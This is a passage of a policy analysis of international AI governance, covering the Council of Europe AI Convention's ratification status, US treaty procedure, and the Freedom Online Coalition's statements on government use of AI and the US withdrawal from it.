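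The bargain has so far produced signatures but hardly any ratifications. Five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none of the five has ratified it. The five include several governments that had threatened to stay away, so the concession on companies probably brought in states that would not have signed a stricter text. The concession mainly disadvantages people outside the EU, who have no AI Act to make up for what the treaty leaves out.

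### What signature commits the United States to

By signing, the United States indicated that it might join. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not become a party. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law. This limited obligation does not require a federal agency to test a system, tell a benefits claimant anything or report to anyone.

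The United States would have to ratify the Convention to be bound by its terms. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. But presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, as executive agreements based on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or their own constitutional powers. The Convention does not specify which route to use, since Article 30 allows "ratification, acceptance or approval".

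The American Society of International Law says in a note that joining would require a vote in the legislature, but it does not discuss executive agreements. There is a reasonable case for using one, because the Convention lets states rely on existing law and American negotiators had kept its terms within what the executive branch could already do. In 2013 President Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution without the Senate, on the basis that existing law was enough to carry it out.

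The case for submitting the AI convention to the Senate is probably stronger. The Senate approved the Budapest Convention in 2006, as it did the main human rights treaties the United States has joined. The AI convention also calls for lasting remedies and independent oversight. Executive orders are a poor way to guarantee these because the next president can revoke them, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110.

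Senators have usually attached reservations to human rights treaties to exclude obligations they dislike, but Article 34 of the Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. This would complicate a Senate vote.

Biden left office without sending the Convention to the Senate. Hoxtell judged ratification under Trump "highly unlikely", citing a government official who had taken part in the negotiations.

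### Where the treaty stands

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June 2026, according to the database's log of changes. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the one ratification, the EU's, on 15 May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private actors through the AI Act.

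The Convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It will take effect three to four months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not itself a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

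The American signature was still in place in October 2026. The United States had not made a declaration on private actors, which is not due until ratification. Signature creates only a limited obligation, and Trump could end it by sending a letter, as he did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. His January 2026 memorandum on withdrawing from international bodies did not withdraw the signature.

His administration appears to have made no public statement about the Convention, but its general view is clear. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive" regulation of technology, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on "sustainable and inclusive" AI, Worldcrunch reported. Canada and Japan signed the Convention on the day Vance spoke.

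If the treaty enters into force, its parties will have a year to agree on the rules of the Conference that reviews their compliance. The United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, would have no vote on those rules.

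## AI work in the Freedom Online Coalition

The Freedom Online Coalition's member governments issue joint statements, coordinate their diplomats at the UN and share information. Unlike the Convention, the coalition creates no legal duties, and its statements on AI include no requirement to report progress and no penalty for ignoring them.

In *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom*, internet policy specialist Komaitis (2026) traces the coalition to a 2011 conference in The Hague, where Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, argued that people should have the same rights online as offline. About 15 governments joined at first. Komaitis says the coalition aims to build norms rather than write treaties. The chair passes to a different member each year, and an Advisory Network of about 30 people from civil society, universities and companies comments on the coalition's work.

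The Freedom Online Coalition had a position on AI before Blinken took office. Its 2020 *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, issued when the coalition had 32 members, is mostly about repression. The members were particularly worried about facial recognition and about software that automatically removes or hides online posts. But they also called on states to assess the human rights risks of their own AI systems, before and during use, and to provide an effective remedy for violations. The statement therefore already contained the main ideas of the State Department's later work in the coalition under Blinken, though in very general form.

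### The American chairmanship

At the first Summit for Democracy, in December 2021, Biden promised to strengthen the Freedom Online Coalition's diplomacy. Blinken announced in June 2022 that the United States would chair the coalition in 2023, and he took over from Canada's foreign minister, Mélanie Joly. The coalition set four policy priorities for the year: protecting fundamental freedoms, countering digital authoritarianism and the misuse of technology, developing human rights safeguards for AI, and widening digital inclusion.

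The Freedom Online Coalition's most important result for AI was its *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), which are only partly about AI. The United States led the drafting, and all 36 members at the time adopted the principles by consensus in March 2023. Eleven other governments endorsed them at the second Summit for Democracy. The principles are voluntary and address three practices: using internet controls to suppress rights, combining video surveillance with AI to track people persistently "without an appropriate legal basis", and using big data to target dissidents, journalists or minorities.

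The second item would cover a city's police who, without a proper legal basis, connect street cameras to face-matching software and use it to follow a journalist from her home to her meetings. The principles advise governments to check such systems regularly for discriminatory effects, keep records of their use, and give people who seek redress access to a remedy.

The weak point in the coalition's text on surveillance is the legal basis, because a parliament can supply one by passing a law. Members agreed that surveillance should comply with domestic law and international obligations, but only that it "may incorporate" principles such as necessity and proportionality. Human rights bodies generally require both for any interference with privacy. The text does not remove that obligation, but a government could cite its wording to treat the two principles as optional.

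The three practices do not include spyware that breaks into phones, and nothing in the principles is mandatory. That same month, 46 civil society groups asked the governments gathering for the summit to prioritize human rights due diligence for spyware and work towards making it mandatory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Governments and tech investors under pressure to act* (2023). The United States dealt with commercial spyware separately, through visa restrictions, sanctions and a joint commitment that 17 countries had made by 2024.

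Still, the principles apply to democracies' own police and intelligence services, which Blinken seldom discussed in his speeches. The American ambassador Michèle Taylor took the subject to the UN Human Rights Council that October, reading the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) on behalf of 59 countries.

AI was one of the four priorities for 2023, but the coalition issued no new statement on it that year. In a letter in the Freedom Online Coalition's *End of Year Report 2023*, the American team listed the surveillance principles, a set of principles for aid donors, a statement on internet shutdowns during elections, and three new members. The coalition's task force on AI, which Germany chaired with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), held a panel on limiting repressive uses of AI. The coalition issued the AI statement nine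 months after the American term ended, when the Netherlands was chair.

### The 2024 statement

Blinken announced it on 23 September 2024 at an event in New York during the UN General Assembly. In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event*, Blinken (2024) repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments. He wanted the members to "move swiftly to implement these principles" and to encourage other countries to do the same.

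He also said that the coalition had grown from 32 members to 41 in four years, and he linked its progress to the American promise of 2021. The numbers are right, since the 2020 statement gives 32 and the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC UNGA 79 Ministerial Side-Event* (2024) records Colombia becoming the 41st member at the event. But the coalition gained three members before the American year, three during it and three in 2024, and it is hard to see a particular American effect in such steady growth.

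In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024), the members called on governments to do seven things:

1. Follow international law, including human rights law, whenever they build, buy or use AI.
2. Assess high-risk systems before using them. This can include checking the purpose, the likely failures, the quality of the data, performance in realistic conditions, and bias.
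3. Monitor systems in use, and let users and outsiders report faults.
4. Train the staff who act on a system's output, partly so that they do not trust it too readily.
5. Publish their policies, disclose high-risk uses, and let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions "when appropriate".
6. Give people whom AI has harmed a human hearing and a remedy, and notify them when a system leads to an adverse decision about their rights or safety.
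7. Apply all this to suppliers through procurement, and keep testing what the suppliers claim.

For the asylum applicant whose statement the software mistranslated, the sixth measure is better than anything in the Profile because it includes individual notice. But an immigration agency could argue that its officer refused her claim and the software only translated a document.

The definition of high-risk AI, given in a footnote, is less helpful. It covers any system that affects "human rights and/or safety", which could include almost any serious government use, and lists healthcare, law enforcement, justice and public benefits as likely areas. It is also a little circular, since an agency has to do part of the assessment to find out whether it should do one.

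The members agreed that a government should not deploy an AI system if its risks are incompatible with the protection of human rights. They also agreed that a government should stop using a deployed system "as soon as is practicable" if its risks exceed an acceptable level and attempts to reduce them have not done enough. Few of the coalition's recommendations are as firm, but the government using the system decides what is acceptable and practicable. A benefits agency whose fraud-screening tool wrongly flags mothers returning to work might say that it cannot stop using the tool until it has hired more investigators, which could take years.

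The statement leaves out national security uses, which the members thought "best addressed through separate processes". This is somewhat at odds with earlier American positions. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled American officials wanting the Convention to cover national security, and the surveillance principles did not exclude it. The United States did have a separate process, and Biden issued his memorandum on AI and national security a month later. In countries without equivalent rules, intelligence agencies get no guidance from the statement.

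### An export of American rules

In March 2024 Shalanda Young, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent federal agencies a memorandum titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the AI in question unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

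The coalition's announcement credits consultation with members, the Advisory Network and the AI task force, but doesn't name a lead drafter. The wording suggests that much of the text came from Young's memorandum to agencies. Young told them to consider how a system might fail "both in isolation and as a result of human users", and the coalition used the same phrase in a longer, almost identical passage. The questions about data also match closely, including whether the data has enough "breadth" for the real situations in which the system will be used. On procurement, both texts recommend "obtaining adequate documentation" to assess what a system can do, as Digital Policy Alert's summary of the memorandum shows. OMB issued a further memorandum on buying AI the day after Blinken's speech.

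The coalition's statement did not keep the mandatory parts of M-24-10. Young wrote that agencies "must" complete an impact assessment with specified contents, whereas the coalition's list of contents begins with "may include". Under M-24-10, people who had not helped develop a system had to review it before use, and agencies had to repeat the review at least once a year. The coalition mentions outside audits as one option among several and sets no interval. Young also attached a list of uses that agencies had to presume were risky, and required any chief AI officer who waived a requirement to write down the reasons and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The coalition's statement has no such list and no body to receive waiver reports.

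Some of this was unavoidable, because nobody can give orders to 41 governments with different legal systems the way OMB can to American agencies. The coalition also added things that a domestic memorandum had little reason to include, such as international labour standards for workers in a supplier's supply chain. Young told agencies not to use AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. The coalition's test for giving up a system was whether the risks were compatible with human rights, which in principle can rule out a system however much money it saves.

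The United States mostly brought to the coalition the questions an agency should ask about its use of AI, but not the domestic requirements for a deadline, an independent reviewer and an office that checks the answers.

### The State Department's own compliance

On the day Blinken urged other governments to act swiftly, his department published its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024), which described several existing practices. Staff had to check all generative AI output themselves, a separate team tested systems, and the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor had a vote on the committee that steered the department's use of AI.

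But ten weeks before the deadline, the department was still "developing" its internal guidance on AI that affects people's rights. Under the plan, which is written largely in the future tense, officials running such a system "will be required" to get Graviss's approval, follow the minimum practices and certify every year that they are doing so. The department had also not set its own criteria for granting waivers.

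The larger omission is that the plan does not explain how people outside the department, such as visa applicants, would find out that AI had contributed to a refusal, or where they could complain. Notice and remedy are the sixth thing the coalition asked of governments. The gap may partly reflect the templates OMB provided for these plans. On this evidence, the department was practising some of what Blinken recommended and had promised to do more, but the plan does not show whether it kept that promise.

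Trump's budget office (OMB) replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 but kept more of it than one might expect. It told agencies to adopt minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI", a category FedScoop considered similar to Biden's. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the practices include human oversight, appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stopping systems that do not comply. Agencies must still publish a yearly list of their AI uses. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, also describes the new policy as a continuation.

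The emphasis changed. MeriTalk reported that the White House now wanted chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would carry out the guidance. Still, the domestic rules survived the change of president much better than the diplomacy based on them. In mid-2025, federal agencies had binding instructions to do several of the things in the coalition's statement, while the administration was losing interest in the coalition.

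### Whether voluntary statements change anything

Governments can sign a statement and carry on as before, a criticism that one of the coalition's own members came close to making. At the ministerial meeting during the United States' year as chair, Anders Tang Friborg, a senior Danish diplomat, told his colleagues that they had a responsibility "to show and not tell". He said that agreeing on a vision was different from building effective accountability and oversight (Freedom Online Coalition, 2024).

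Defenders reply that the coalition works through political pressure. Komaitis's best example is Iran in 2022, when the government blocked the internet during mass protests. He writes that the coalition's joint statement helped coordinate pressure on technology companies to provide ways around the block, and gave them the political legitimacy to intervene. This is a believable account of how a non-binding text can matter, although he does not identify a company that acted because of it. The 2024 AI statement is a harder test because it asks governments to restrain themselves, whereas in the Iran case democracies were criticising another government.

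The best evidence of such restraint comes from the Netherlands. In *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025), the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of a June 2025 session, Dutch cyber ambassador Ernst Noorman said a biased system for detecting welfare fraud had caused one of his country's worst human rights failures. The government had since begun to use human rights impact assessments, and its public register listed more than a thousand algorithms. These reforms closely resemble the second and fifth measures, but Noorman presented them as lessons from the scandal and did not credit the coalition. The American case is similar, because M-24-10 came before the statement that borrowed from it.

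In both countries, the coalition's text described what a government was already doing for its own reasons. It may have been more useful to officials in countries starting from nothing, who could copy a ready-made list. There is little evidence either way, partly because the coalition never asked members to report. Its members seem to have noticed the problem. The coalition's *Program of Action 2026* (2025) makes the "implementation and uptake" of existing statements one of the year's activities, through training, briefings and peer learning, but does not add a reporting requirement.

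### The American exit

The coalition launched a new AI statement at the Internet Governance Forum session where Noorman spoke. The Netherlands, Germany and ICNL had led the update of the 2020 text. The coalition had issued its 2024 statement in the name of all its members, but the new one, the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), is in the name of "the undersigned", which suggests that at least one member would not agree to it. Twenty-four members and Taiwan, an observer, signed it, but the United States did not.

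That is unsurprising, because the signatories warned about disinformation and AI's effects on the environment and gender equality, and a month later the White House told NIST to remove similar subjects from its AI framework. The signatories also welcomed the Convention, wanted governments to require human rights due diligence from AI developers where appropriate, and wrote that technology companies could have an "oversized impact on policy" even in democracies.

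However, countries that did not sign the statement did not necessarily oppose it. Eighteen of the 40 members that the State Department listed in September 2024 did not sign, including Australia, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Norway had been one of the first countries to sign the Convention. Ghana did not sign the statement either, although the head of its cybersecurity authority spoke in favour of the statement's aims on the launch panel.

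The American position became clear on 7 January 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the Freedom Online Coalition seventh among the non-UN bodies. The list followed a review that Trump had ordered from Rubio in February 2025.

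The administration gave reasons for the list as a whole but none specific to the coalition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) criticizes bodies that undermine American sovereignty, promote "globalist agendas" or spend taxpayers' money with little result. NewsNation (2026) quoted Rubio describing the organizations as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary".

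The sovereignty argument is weak because the coalition cannot require its members to do anything. The complaint about results is stronger, and critics of voluntary statements had made similar complaints for years. But those critics wanted firmer commitments, and leaving the coalition does nothing to produce them.

Komaitis expects the coalition to survive with less influence, because American trade, security and aid policy will no longer back its statements. He also thinks the withdrawal gives China more room to promote state control of the internet. *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, finds the symbolism of the withdrawals as a whole obvious but their practical effect harder to measure, since the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies. This view fits the coalition's AI work better, because the United States had dropped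 out of that work by June 2025. Germany announced at the launch that month that it would double its funding for the coalition.

Switzerland took the chair for 2026 and focused the AI work on the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July. For the occasion, the coalition released a statement calling for human rights impact assessments, human oversight and independent scrutiny of AI systems, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026). But its endorsers were current and former members of the Advisory Network, as Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, so the statement does not commit the coalition's 41 governments, even politically.
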